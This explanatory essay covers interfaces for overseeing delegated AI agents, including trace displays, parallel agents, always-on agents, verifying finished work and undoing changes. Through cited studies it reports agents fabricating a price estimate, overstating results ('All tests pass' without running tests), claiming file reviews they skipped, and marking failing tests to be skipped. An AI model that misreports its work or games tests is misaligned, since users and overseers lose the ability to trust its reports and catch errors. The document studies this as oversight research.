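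A progress bar is a poor fit for an agent's run. The Lisbon agent might be nearly finished when it finds that the hotel is full on the last night. It would then have to look for other hotels or an earlier flight home, and a bar that had reached 80% would have to drop back to 50%. The agent might also stop to wait for the user to answer a question, and a user who has left the room won't know that it has stopped. A daily user of agents, interviewed by Pu and colleagues for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, said a job might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

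Pu and colleagues tried having a language model predict the length of a wait from the request and the first signs of work. The predictions were too inaccurate to use, tended to overestimate the wait, and depended heavily on the model and product. The researchers suspect that agents' waits are harder to predict than compile times because agents often branch and backtrack. One failed attempt doesn't show that waits can't be predicted, and an agent that had already moved fifty trips might predict fairly well how long the next would take.

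A display can still show facts that ordinary code can track with certainty. "Working for four minutes, nothing paid yet, no answer needed" would help the Lisbon user more than a guess that the task is 60% done, although the agent might need an answer a minute later.

### What each display shows and hides

Products and research prototypes use several kinds of display in place of a bar.

| Display | What it shows | What it hides |
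|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Every action and stated reason, in order | The few choices that matter, among many routine lines |
| Summary | The main events in a few sentences | Anything the model left out or got wrong |
| Step list or flowchart | The order of the work and the current step | How well the agent carried out each step |
| Goal-based view | Which requirements the work meets and what the agent assumed | How the agent got there, and requirements nobody listed |
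| Notification | That the agent has finished or needs something | Everything in between |

A step list for the Lisbon trip could tick "check hotel" without showing that the hotel had only three free nights. A goal-based view could show "same hotel" as met and "four nights" as unmet, which is more useful to someone who looks at it for ten seconds.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) compared several of these displays in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They first had 12 employees of a large technology company run three jobs at once in Magentic-UI, which lists the agent's actions with summaries in between. The participants found the text wordy and repetitive. One job was to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had made up an estimate of the youth price because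 it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Two people caught this, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be looking then. Even careful reading didn't always help, because the trace could be wrong. In a pizza order, it recorded three items added to the cart when the cart held two, and the participant believed it.

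In a second study, 12 people judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct, using summaries that the researchers had made by hand. Participants correctly judged 39% of the faulty answers with a flowchart, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The list took longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the others. Each type of summary was tested on a different set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

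People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Flowcharts are particularly prone to this problem, because an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a page along the way. The researchers then built an improved display around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

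A busy display can also make work look better than it is. Pu and colleagues cite research on the "labor illusion", in which visible signs of computation raised people's opinion of a result regardless of its quality. A long stream of reasoning may therefore reassure a user who hasn't understood any of it.

Users disagree about how much they want to see. *Designing AI agents that know when to step back* describes early tests in which some people found a highly visible agent exhausting, while others appreciated its guidance. The prototype automatically showed more when a task looked risky or the user seemed unsure, and less afterwards. Several participants didn't notice the changes until somebody pointed them out, which the article presents as a sign that the adjustment worked well. But a user who doesn't know that the display is showing less may take the lack of warnings to mean that nothing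 has gone wrong.

### Sidecar

Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 engineers, designers and researchers at one large technology company. Ten often watched their agents to catch mistakes. One had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder, but most couldn't make sense of the trace and felt they were wasting time. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. People who left often stayed away longer than they meant to. They wanted something useful to do during the wait, but not pop-ups or instructions.

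The researchers built Sidecar, a browser extension that adds a second chat beside the agent's. Sidecar reads the conversation, the trace and the unfinished work. Below the second chat, it lists decisions the agent made that the user didn't ask for, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs. It also lists ideas the user might want to explore. The user can ask Sidecar questions or draft the next request there. Sidecar can't change the work, and nothing reaches the agent until the user sends it.

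In the test, 16 people each did one task with Sidecar and one without. Half made short videos and half built small web applications. The typical wait lasted a little over a minute. Participants spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They left the agent's tab during 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and 7 of 63 with it. Afterwards they rated both versions from 1 to 7.

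| Median rating | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| My attention drifted from the task | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| I made more progress while the agent worked | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| I felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5 | Yes |
| I considered alternatives I wouldn't have thought of | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 | Yes |
| I noticed choices I hadn't asked for | 5 | 6 | No |
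| I understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5 | No |

Participants welcomed some of the extra mental work because it meant thinking about their own project. But they also had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. One participant was comfortable thinking one step ahead, until new suggestions kept arriving and each required thinking another step ahead. A designer had deliberately left the choice of algorithm to the agent and didn't want to hear about it. They would rather have known where the agent got its fonts and spacing.

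The result for unrequested choices is disappointing, since listing them was one of Sidecar's main purposes. But the survey could easily have missed a modest improvement, because it had only 16 participants and the rating was already 5 without Sidecar. In the interviews, though, six participants said they noticed an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, and one interrupted it for that reason. Still, many participants said they had watched Sidecar instead of the agent's code, so it partly replaced one thing to watch with another.

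The tasks were also assigned, five participants mentioned the novelty, and the study didn't measure whether the videos and applications were better. The study is good evidence that a side chat can keep people's attention on a task during short waits, but it can't show whether the list of decisions or the chat itself was responsible.

### Showing the paths an agent didn't take

Researchers at the University of Washington tried showing users what the agent could have done differently. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) give the example of a teacher who has an agent find the price of aquarium tickets for a school trip. The agent assumes that the children all live in the state. The price matches the website when the teacher checks it, but on arrival the teacher finds out that the school owes more. Checking what the agent did wouldn't have revealed the problem,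 because the teacher didn't know that residence affected the price.

They tested the idea on data analysis, where experts had worked out nine defensible ways to analyse each of two datasets. One dataset concerned whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and the nine results ranged from negative to positive. The 48 participants, who knew some statistics, saw a single analysis for one dataset, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other dataset, they saw three or all nine analyses side by side, with the choices behind each. They recorded their own estimate before and after.

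The researchers measured how far people moved towards an extreme result:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (displayed result − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 20 and ends at 16 gave it a weight of 0.6. When participants saw several analyses, the weight fell by about 0.28, so the same person would end at about 13. Participants' final estimates were also closer to the middle of the nine results.

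For these gains, participants spent about 138 seconds longer reviewing several analyses than one and found the job more mentally demanding, but two-thirds still preferred the display with several. Showing nine analyses instead of three changed their estimates only slightly more. When asked what they would try next, only six people named a specific alternative method or variable, which suggests that users won't think of most alternatives unless they see them.

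The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit, because the single analysis was always extreme. If an agent usually takes a moderate approach, its user has less to gain from seeing the alternatives. But this study measured a change in people's judgement, while the Sidecar study mostly measured where participants spent their time and how they felt. Both found that learning about the agent's choices takes mental effort.

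Sidecar lists those choices during the work, while a path map shows them afterwards so that the agent can work without interruptions. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes a system called PISTA that, before the agent begins, lists decisions people may want to make. It does this because people in a preliminary study noticed an agent's unstated decisions only after the agent had carried them out.

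For the Lisbon trip, the user would need to see the alternatives before the airline takes payment. Three would probably be enough: three nights in the same hotel, four nights in another, or four nights split between two hotels.

### The ironies of automation

All of these displays depend on somebody paying attention. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, explained why this is difficult. Designers automate a process partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the jobs they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator usually ends up monitoring the machinery and taking over when it fails.

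Automation makes both monitoring and taking over harder. Operators who seldom run a process by hand lose their skill, yet they have to take over when the process behaves abnormally and needs the most skill. Monitoring is hard because, as Bainbridge noted from research on vigilance, even motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Users who approve prompts without reading them do something similar.

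Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or from more information, the person can't check the decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. The people who accepted an agent's wrong answer because its process looked reasonable were making this kind of judgment.

Later experiments measured how often people miss the failures of an automatic system. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers did two tasks by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They detected about 82% of these faults when the system's reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. They caught nearly all of them when monitoring the gauges was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010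 review found the same complacency in experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

These conditions resemble those of delegation. People hand work to agents so that they can do something else, and they have little reason to check on an agent that is consistently good. As agents make fewer mistakes, users may catch a smaller share of the ones that remain. Total harm could still fall because there would be fewer mistakes, but it would be unwise to rely on users as the final safeguard.

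Some products still rely on the user to watch the agent work. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent describes a "watch mode" that requires the user's supervision on certain sites, and it also advises users to keep monitoring the agent. People can supervise an agent for a few sensitive minutes, but research on vigilance strongly suggests that they can't do it for an afternoon of routine browsing.

A second program can watch instead and raise an alarm, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. Agents are easier to supervise than industrial plants in one respect, though, because they can be paused. An operator usually can't pause a chemical reaction to think about it, but an agent rescheduling a trip can stop before it pays and wait all evening if necessary. Designers can therefore replace much of the watching with a few well-placed stops.

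### Several agents at once

A user with one agent may have little to do while it works, which makes it tempting to start another. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers including Jacob Crandall, Michael Goodrich and Dan Olsen developed an estimate of how many robots one person can handle, called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. If an agent can work unattended for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of the user's time, the user can attend to four other agents for three minutes each while it works. The estimate is therefore that one user can handle five agents (12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5).

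With five agents on this schedule, the user is busy every minute, but only if each agent needs help exactly when the user has finished with the previous one. If the times vary at random around the same averages, two agents will sometimes need the user at once and one will have to wait. The standard queueing model for one mechanic looking after several machines gives an average wait of about 3.7 minutes each time an agent needs help. The five agents then do only as much work as four that never had to wait.

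Switching takes time as well. Before answering an agent's question about the hotel, the user has to remember what the trip was for and what the agent had already tried. An agent may also sit idle because the user hasn't noticed that it has stopped. Adding these delays to the interaction time gives a lower estimate:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If an agent spends three minutes waiting for the user to notice, finish something else and catch up, the estimate falls to 12 ÷ 6 + 1 = 3. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) included such delays in a simulation of one person controlling several drones, and the estimated number of drones that person could control fell by up to 67%. The biggest cause was operators losing track of the situation. Even with highly automated drones that called for help only in exceptional cases, the number fell by 36%.

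A drone may run out of fuel while it waits, whereas an agent usually only loses time. But neglect time is harder to estimate for agents, because an agent can go wrong in its third minute and look busy for another nine. By the strict definition, its neglect time is then three minutes. That lowers the estimate from five agents to two, and the user cannot tell which figure applies.

Keeping track of several agents is a strain. Four participants in the Sidecar study said they ran more than one, and one described skipping from conversation to conversation to keep up. Even with one agent, somebody who turns to another task has to monitor both, because the agent may finish or stall at any time. One participant told Pu and colleagues, "your vigilance is everywhere".

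Better displays should raise fan-out by shortening the interaction time. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. The user can open a desk to see a feed of the agent's activity, a timeline, a terminal or a detailed log. Eight people answered questions about what agents had done, such as how long a step took or which files the agent produced. With AgentGUI, they took an average of 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing dashboard. If the three minutes of interaction in the first estimate shrank in the same proportion as the time per question, that estimate would rise from five agents to seven.

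That reading is optimistic, because the participants knew what to look for and the quiz included guidance on where to find it. A user returning to five agents has to find out which one has a problem, which the study didn't test.

AgentGUI can also use another language model as a manager, which checks idle agents' work against their tasks and sends them back if something is missing. In a test with 15 files to produce, one check by the manager raised a small model's completion rate from 44% to 78% and a larger model's from 92% to 98%. The test scored only whether the files existed, so it shows only that a manager can catch missing work. Bainbridge's question about the alarm applies to the manager too, since the user will tend to stop checking agents whose work the manager has approved.

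### Agents that stay on

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced "always-on agents", which work for their users indefinitely rather than until a task ends. According to the Japanese version, *dots のご紹介*, each dot has its own computer in the cloud, can work around the clock, learns from feedback and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Users can reach it through ChatGPT, text messages, workplace chat or a voice call. By December, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots were available worldwide on the ordinary Plus subscription. Bonifacic (2026), in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, reported that users would soon be able to control several dots.

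OpenAI says dots take on "ongoing responsibilities". A dot might watch for flats that suit the user's budget, or catch an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It might also notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and start a refund request once the user approves. These are the company's illustrations, not test results. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, found in the help pages that dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, but that this unprompted work is read-only.

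*当AI开始替你行动，界面开始不再像界面* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu about interfaces for agents that act on their own, distinguishes tasks, which end when they are done, from responsibilities, which are never completed but can be active, suspended, escalated to the user or revoked. The essay describes a hypothetical home screen that shows only what the agents are working towards, what has changed, and what the user has to decide.

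The Lisbon user might ask an agent to look after all future trips as well as move this one. Looking after future trips would require several things that moving one trip didn't.

| | Moving the Lisbon trip | Looking after the user's travel |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the work | The user's request | A trigger, such as an airline moving a flight by over an hour |
| Spending limit | €150 in total | An amount per change and another per month |
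| End of permission | When both bookings have moved | A date after which the user must renew it |
| Status | Working, waiting for an answer or finished | Active, paused, waiting for an answer or withdrawn |
| Reports | One at the end | Changes and decisions, plus a sign that the checks still run |

Without a monthly limit, an agent that may spend €150 on each change could do so every week. A renewal date gives the user a reason to reconsider old instructions. Someone who once told an agent to choose the cheapest flight may have developed a bad back since, and if they aren't making a new request, nothing prompts them to mention it.

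The last row covers silence from the agent. A user who hears nothing for three weeks can't tell whether no flight has changed or the agent lost access to the airline account on the second day. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes a page where people can review and manage their recurring tasks. If a task stops responding, OpenAI advises users to check there for a pause or a pending approval, and to confirm that the app account is still connected. This helps only users who suspect that something is wrong. A line such as "last checked at 8 a.m., no changes" would let users see that the agent was still running, and ordinary code could produce it.

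An agent may also stay silent on purpose. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026) describes SpotMe, an assistant that decides when to join in. Some of the 16 participants couldn't tell whether it had chosen to stay silent or was slow. They then saw a record of its decisions, including decisions to do nothing, and all 16 agreed that the record helped them understand the assistant. They didn't always agree with the decisions. One participant accepted one silence but responded to another with "Don't stay silent next time."

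A record of everything an always-on agent decided not to mention would soon be as unreadable as any other trace. A short weekly sample might be enough for the user to correct the agent's judgement, for example by telling it that a 50-minute change to a flight is worth a message when the user has a connection to catch.

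## Checking the result and undoing mistakes

When the Lisbon agent finishes, it might write, "Done! Your flights and hotel are now a week later." All of that could be true even though the user has lost a night at the hotel. The user needs evidence other than the agent's message to discover the loss, and then needs a way to reverse the agent's changes.

### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

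In older automation, designers chose what an operator would see, and instruments supplied the readings. An agent's closing report comes from the same language model that did the work, so a mistake in the work can carry over into the report. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such reports with automatic logs from a collection of 5,851 real programming sessions. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

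Any summary leaves most things out, so that figure isn't alarming by itself. But when agents had departed from their plans, their reports tended to match the plan better than the work, which is more worrying. The measure is coarse because it compares only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, but individual cases are easy to understand. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files for text and had not run them.

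Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, read 435 reports from the same collection and found that 37% contained at least one claim about the work that was false or went beyond the evidence. They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often when the agent had made real progress. One agent had to update a proposed code change. It made the update, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the proposal was still out of date.

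Agents also overstate how thorough their reviews are. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had 12 models review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and describe how they had done it. The files were short enough for each model to read them all. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent saw a single distinctive line from it. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

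These were mid-2026 models, and later ones may report more accurately. The studies are also almost entirely about software work. Still, a traveller would have a harder time checking an agent's report than these programmers, who had logs and files to compare it with.

### Other evidence of finished work

A user who doesn't want to rely on the agent's account has several alternatives.

| Evidence | What it proves | Cost of reading it | Who can read it |
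|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | Only what the agent claims | Seconds | Anyone |
| File differences | Which contents changed, but not whether the changes are right | Grows with the size of the change | People who know the material, such as programmers for code |
| Tests | That the work passed those particular checks | Seconds for the result, much longer to judge what the tests cover | Anyone can read "passed", but judging the tests takes a specialist |
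| Receipt from an outside service | What that service recorded | Seconds for a booking confirmation | Anyone, if it is in ordinary language |
| Screenshots or a replay | What the screen showed at those moments | Often several minutes | Anyone who knows what to look for |

A diff shows the old and new versions of a file together and marks what has changed. A similar display would work for a trip. A line reading "Nights: 4 → 3" would show the shorter stay immediately, provided the software took both numbers from the hotel's records and not from the agent's message.

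Tests are quick to read, which makes it tempting to trust them too much. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, reports that some treated test results as guarantees that code was correct, partly because agents' code was hard to review. But a test covers only the conditions its author thought of. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program, and the plug-in started in 19 milliseconds, but it hung when the user tried it with the real program. An agent can also interfere with the tests. Mittal and colleagues collected a complaint from Reddit about an agent that marked failing tests to be skipped.

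The advantage of a receipt is that someone other than the agent writes it. If the hotel emails a confirmation directly to the user, a confused agent can't alter it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a general version in which every service an agent calls signs a record of the call with the service's own digital key. The service encrypts the record so that only the agent's owner can read it, then adds it to a public log that nobody can edit undetected. The agent never holds the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement in which the software running the agent signs the receipts. That would catch a language model claiming a search it never made, but the user would have to trust whoever runs the software.

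Figuera acknowledges that an action involving no outside service produces no receipt, that a dishonest service could sign a false one, and that services currently have no incentive to issue them. The proposed receipts would also be hard for a traveller to use, because they contain digital fingerprints of the request and the response instead of the text. The traveller could use a fingerprint to confirm that a copy of the hotel's answer is genuine, but couldn't learn from it that the stay is three nights long.

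Mittal and colleagues recommend screenshots or short replays, which would let users check the work without relying on the agent's report. A picture of the shopping cart would have revealed the missing item in the pizza order. But pictures take time to examine. In the last of the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people judging answers from an agent's trace and screenshots took almost four minutes per answer and were right 73% of the time. In an earlier test, some people overlooked errors because they hadn't opened every screenshot. Screenshots also can't show pages the agent never visited.

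For the Lisbon trip, the airline and hotel confirmations are probably the most useful check for the effort, because they take a minute to read and come from the companies that will honour the bookings. They don't prove that the agent did nothing else, such as writing to the client, so the user would also want a list of sent messages from the mail program.

### The load of checking

In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, a false claim, once discovered, took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time to deal with. A few long cases raised the averages, and the medians were three messages and 5.6 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. These figures cover only false claims that users noticed, so they leave out the effects of those that nobody caught.

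Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses a language model to compare each claim in a report with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to look for such claims. However, a detector of this kind can check claims only against the log, so it could find that an agent never ran the tests, but not that the hotel later lost the booking.

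In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the changes join the main program. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise.

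Reviewing also changed a great deal, so these results may not show that the company doubled its output without losing quality. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. People left written comments on 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% afterwards. Throughout the period, people approved about half of pull requests without any comment.

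The steady share of reversals is evidence against a sudden rise in changes so bad that someone had to remove them. It doesn't show that reviewers, human or automated, still caught as many mistakes, because a reversal happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides that removing the change is better than patching it. As He and colleagues point out, their measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The number of reversals per developer did rise, but more slowly than the number of pull requests.

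The result also doesn't prove that the lost human review was valuable. Some of it may have been routine approval that rarely caught mistakes, and the automated reviewers may have replaced part of the rest. To tell these possibilities apart, somebody would have to record which mistakes each kind of review caught.

### Measuring oversight by what people do

Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, propose recording something close to this. Their October 2026 workshop paper defines a "delegation trace" for each task, which covers the user's behaviour as well as the AI's:

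delegation trace = ⟨scope, oversight, recovery⟩

Scope is how much of the task the user handed over and how central that part was. Oversight is the checking the user did afterwards, such as inspecting evidence or revising the AI's work. Recovery is whether the user noticed a problem, stopped or reversed the AI's contribution, and took back control. The trace would come from ordinary software events, and researchers would interpret it alongside the time pressure, the stakes, and how competent the user thought the AI was.

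The three parts only make sense together, because a user can delegate less and still supervise worse. Suppose one user hands over the whole Lisbon trip, opens the hotel's confirmation, sees that it lists three nights instead of four, and gets the fourth back within an hour. Another hands over only the hotel booking, reads nothing, and learns about the missing night at check-in.

The proposal came from an online study in which 56 people, mostly computing students, judged AI answers to questions about short videos. After each of 392 answers, they said how they would handle a similar task in future. They chose to use the AI and verify its work 59% of the time, reject its help 29% and delegate fully 12%. Even when they trusted the AI highly, they chose verification or rejection in 79% of cases. But the study measured only intentions, and people may check less often than they intend to. The reviewers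 at He and colleagues' company could also check changes, but many approved them without comment.

Chiatti and colleagues have not yet implemented or validated delegation traces. One difficulty will be that a log can record that a user opened the hotel's confirmation but not that they read it. Recovery is also visible only when something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed, so a trace without any recovery could mean that there were no errors or that the user missed one. The researchers suggest planting errors in a future experiment to distinguish the two cases.

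Even with these problems, the measure is a stricter test of a product than whether it has an approval button. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluations cover what people detect, how well they intervene, how long it takes, how demanding it is and whether they recover. It adds that an agent that asks for approval after taking an irreversible step has notified the user but hasn't given them control.

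### Undo after a delegated task

When someone deletes a paragraph in a word processor, the program stores the text and its position, so pressing undo puts the paragraph back. This works because the user knows which action they want to reverse, the program has the information needed to reverse it, and the action affected nothing outside the program.

An agent's run can fail on all of these counts. As Erickson pointed out, the user may notice a mistake late, perhaps after thirty more actions, some of which depended on it. Undoing only the latest action would leave the mistake in place, while undoing all thirty would also destroy good work. And much of what the agent changed belongs to somebody else. *Revisable by Design* (2026) says that software can always return an agent's own context to an earlier point but can only partly restore the outside world. Rewinding the conversation in a chat product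 could therefore remove the Lisbon change from the screen while the new tickets remain valid.

One way to undo an agent's mistakes is to save a snapshot of the files before it starts, which the user can restore later. This is simple and reliable for anything the user's own computer controls, but restoring the snapshot also removes any changes the user has made since. Staging avoids this problem by having the agent work on a separate copy, which replaces the original only when the user accepts it.

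Delayed sending suits messages. Gmail can hold an email for up to 30 seconds after the user presses Send, which helps people who notice a mistake immediately. Someone who has left an agent to work won't be looking then, so the delay would have to last until they return. If the message then goes out unless the user objects, the design has the same weakness as the countdown on the Dutch naval interface.

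For changes in other companies' systems, the remaining option is often a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one. *POLAR* (2026) traces the method to a 1987 paper on databases by Garcia-Molina and Salem, who called it a saga. The programmer divides a long job into small steps and pairs each with an action that offsets it. If a later step fails, the software runs the offsetting actions in reverse order.

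Suppose the agent pays €90 to change the flights and the hotel then refuses the new dates. The compensating action is to change the flights back, which costs another €90 and works only if the old seats are still free. The user would end up with the original trip and a bill for €180. That exceeds the €150 limit the user had set, so the agent may not be able to finish. A spending limit therefore has to leave room for reversing the work, or the agent has to ask before starting something it can't afford to undo.

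An agent's permission can run out, as well as its money. The Lisbon grant ended when both bookings had moved, so an agent that learned of a mistake the next morning would have no authority to correct it. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any way of rolling back, and none tested reversing outside effects after an agent's authority had lapsed. One remedy would be a second permission that lasts perhaps a day longer than the main one and only lets the agent reverse its own changes.

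Agents also make sagas harder to write, because a programmer can't pair steps with offsetting actions in advance when the agent chooses its steps as it goes. Some systems have a language model work out the offsetting action, but *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that the model may hallucinate, for example when it has to supply the details of the original booking. It would be safer if whoever builds the tool for changing flights also built one for changing them back.

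### Which steps of the Lisbon trip the user can reverse

How much an interface has to do beforehand depends on how much it can repair afterwards.

| Step | Class | What the interface needs |
|---|---|---|
| Move the trip in the user's calendar | Reversible | The old entry, saved, and a button that restores it |
| Hold a new seat without paying | Reversible | A button to release the seat, and the time when the hold ends |
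| Pay to change the flights | Reversible at a cost, while the old seats are free | The price of changing back, before the user pays |
| Ask the hotel for a late check-in | Reversible at a cost, by sending a correction | A copy of the message and a draft correction |
| Change the hotel dates in a busy week | Irreversible once another guest takes the old room | The exact new nights, and approval before the old room goes |
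| Write to the client | Irreversible | The recipient and full text, for approval before sending |

An action's reversibility can change by the hour. If a fare allows free changes until midnight, the flight is fully reversible in the evening and expensive to reverse the next morning. A permanent label on each type of action would therefore mislead the user. "You can change back free until midnight" is more useful than "reversible" because it gives the user a deadline for checking the result.

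The order of the steps affects the risk too. An agent could book the new hotel dates with free cancellation, then change the flights, and cancel the old room last. If the airline had no seats, the user would have lost nothing. But the Lisbon grant didn't allow new bookings, so a limit intended to prevent mistakes would also block one of the safest ways to make the change.

An undo button should show which effects it can't reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a dialog that previews which steps a rollback would restore and marks the effects it can't offset. In the Lisbon example, the dialog might offer to restore the calendar free of charge and the flights for €90, and state that the client has already received the message. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require explicit authorisation for any action that has no compensating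 action. It also notes that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's steps may disturb another's. If a second agent has booked a restaurant in Lisbon for the new week, moving the flights back leaves the user with a reservation they can't use.

### Why coding has the best-developed conventions

Programmers already had most of these methods before agents arrived. Version control programs, which save successive states of a project's files, date from the early 1970s, and Git, the most widely used one today, appeared in 2005. Programmers needed these programs to inspect and combine one another's changes and to undo the bad ones. Agents could use Git without anyone designing a new interface, because it stores and compares text the same way whoever wrote it.

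A programmer can give an agent its own branch, a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the main program. The agent saves its work as commits, or snapshots. When it finishes, a diff shows every line it added or removed, and a pull request puts the diff and the test results in one place for review. If a problem appears after the programmer has accepted the work, Git's revert command makes a new commit that reverses the faulty one and usually keeps later work intact. Staging, snapshots and compensating actions have familiar names in programming and work in much the same way across competing products.

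One of Mittal and colleagues' participants described using these tools after an agent went beyond its task. The participant ran one command to see everything the agent had changed and another to discard it all, then made the small repair themselves. They rated the failure as only slightly serious and said they would probably delegate again. Easy recovery may be part of the reason, but one person's answer isn't enough to establish that.

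These tools can also undo most programming work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that only 0.3% of 355,942 agent actions matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting whole folders or overwriting a project's shared history. The list was narrow, though, and Git can't recall an email or restore a customer database it never stored. Even inside a project, a diff is useful only to someone who has time to read it, and time was short at He and colleagues' company.

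Travel bookings have no equivalent of Git. The flights and the hotel stay are records in two companies' databases, and a customer normally sees only the current version of each. The companies may keep earlier versions, but they don't usually give the traveller or the traveller's agent a command to compare Monday's booking with Tuesday's or restore Monday's.

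## What a shared vocabulary for delegation would need

Git gave programmers a shared vocabulary as well as a tool. A programmer can ask a colleague or any company's agent to "revert the last commit" and expect the same result. A traveller who asks an agent to arrange a trip has no such vocabulary and has to find out what each product means by "approve" or "undo".

A shared vocabulary for delegation would be a small set of terms that products show to their users and build into their software. The terms would have to cover the whole job, mean the same thing in every product and be words that people can learn. Software would also have to enforce the limits they describe, because a model may not follow a limit that is stated only in text.

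### Seven terms for the Lisbon trip

Seven terms cover most of what a user has to settle when handing work to an agent. The goal is the result the user wants and the reason for it. Limits are conditions the result has to meet. Authority is what the agent may do, spend, see and pass on. A trigger is the event that starts the agent working. A question is a decision the agent has to bring back to the user. Evidence is what the user is given to check the work. Recovery covers what the agent can still reverse, what reversing it would involve, and how long that remains possible.

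| Term | What the user and the agent agree | What ordinary code can do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Move my trip a week later, so that I'm in Lisbon for a client meeting on Thursday the 19th | Nothing, because the model has to interpret it |
| Limits | Land by Wednesday evening. Stay four nights in the same hotel | Compare the arrival time and the hotel dates with these limits before paying |
| Authority | Change these two bookings, spend up to €150 and read my calendar. Don't write to the client. This ends on Friday at 6 p.m. | Refuse larger payments, messages to the client's address and anything after the deadline |
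| Trigger | Start now. If the hotel is full, check again every hour until the deadline | Run the checks |
| Question | Ask before accepting fewer nights or another hotel. If I don't answer, change nothing | Hold the payment until the user answers |
| Evidence | Show each company's confirmation beside the old booking, and list every message sent | Fetch the confirmations and the list |
| Recovery | Until Saturday at 6 p.m., change the bookings back if I ask, for up to €90 more | Keep a separate permission and budget for reversing |

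Users wouldn't want to type all this for every trip, so they would write only the goal. The product would fill in the other lines from defaults or earlier trips and let the user correct them. Recovery has its own budget so the agent can afford to reverse the flight change.

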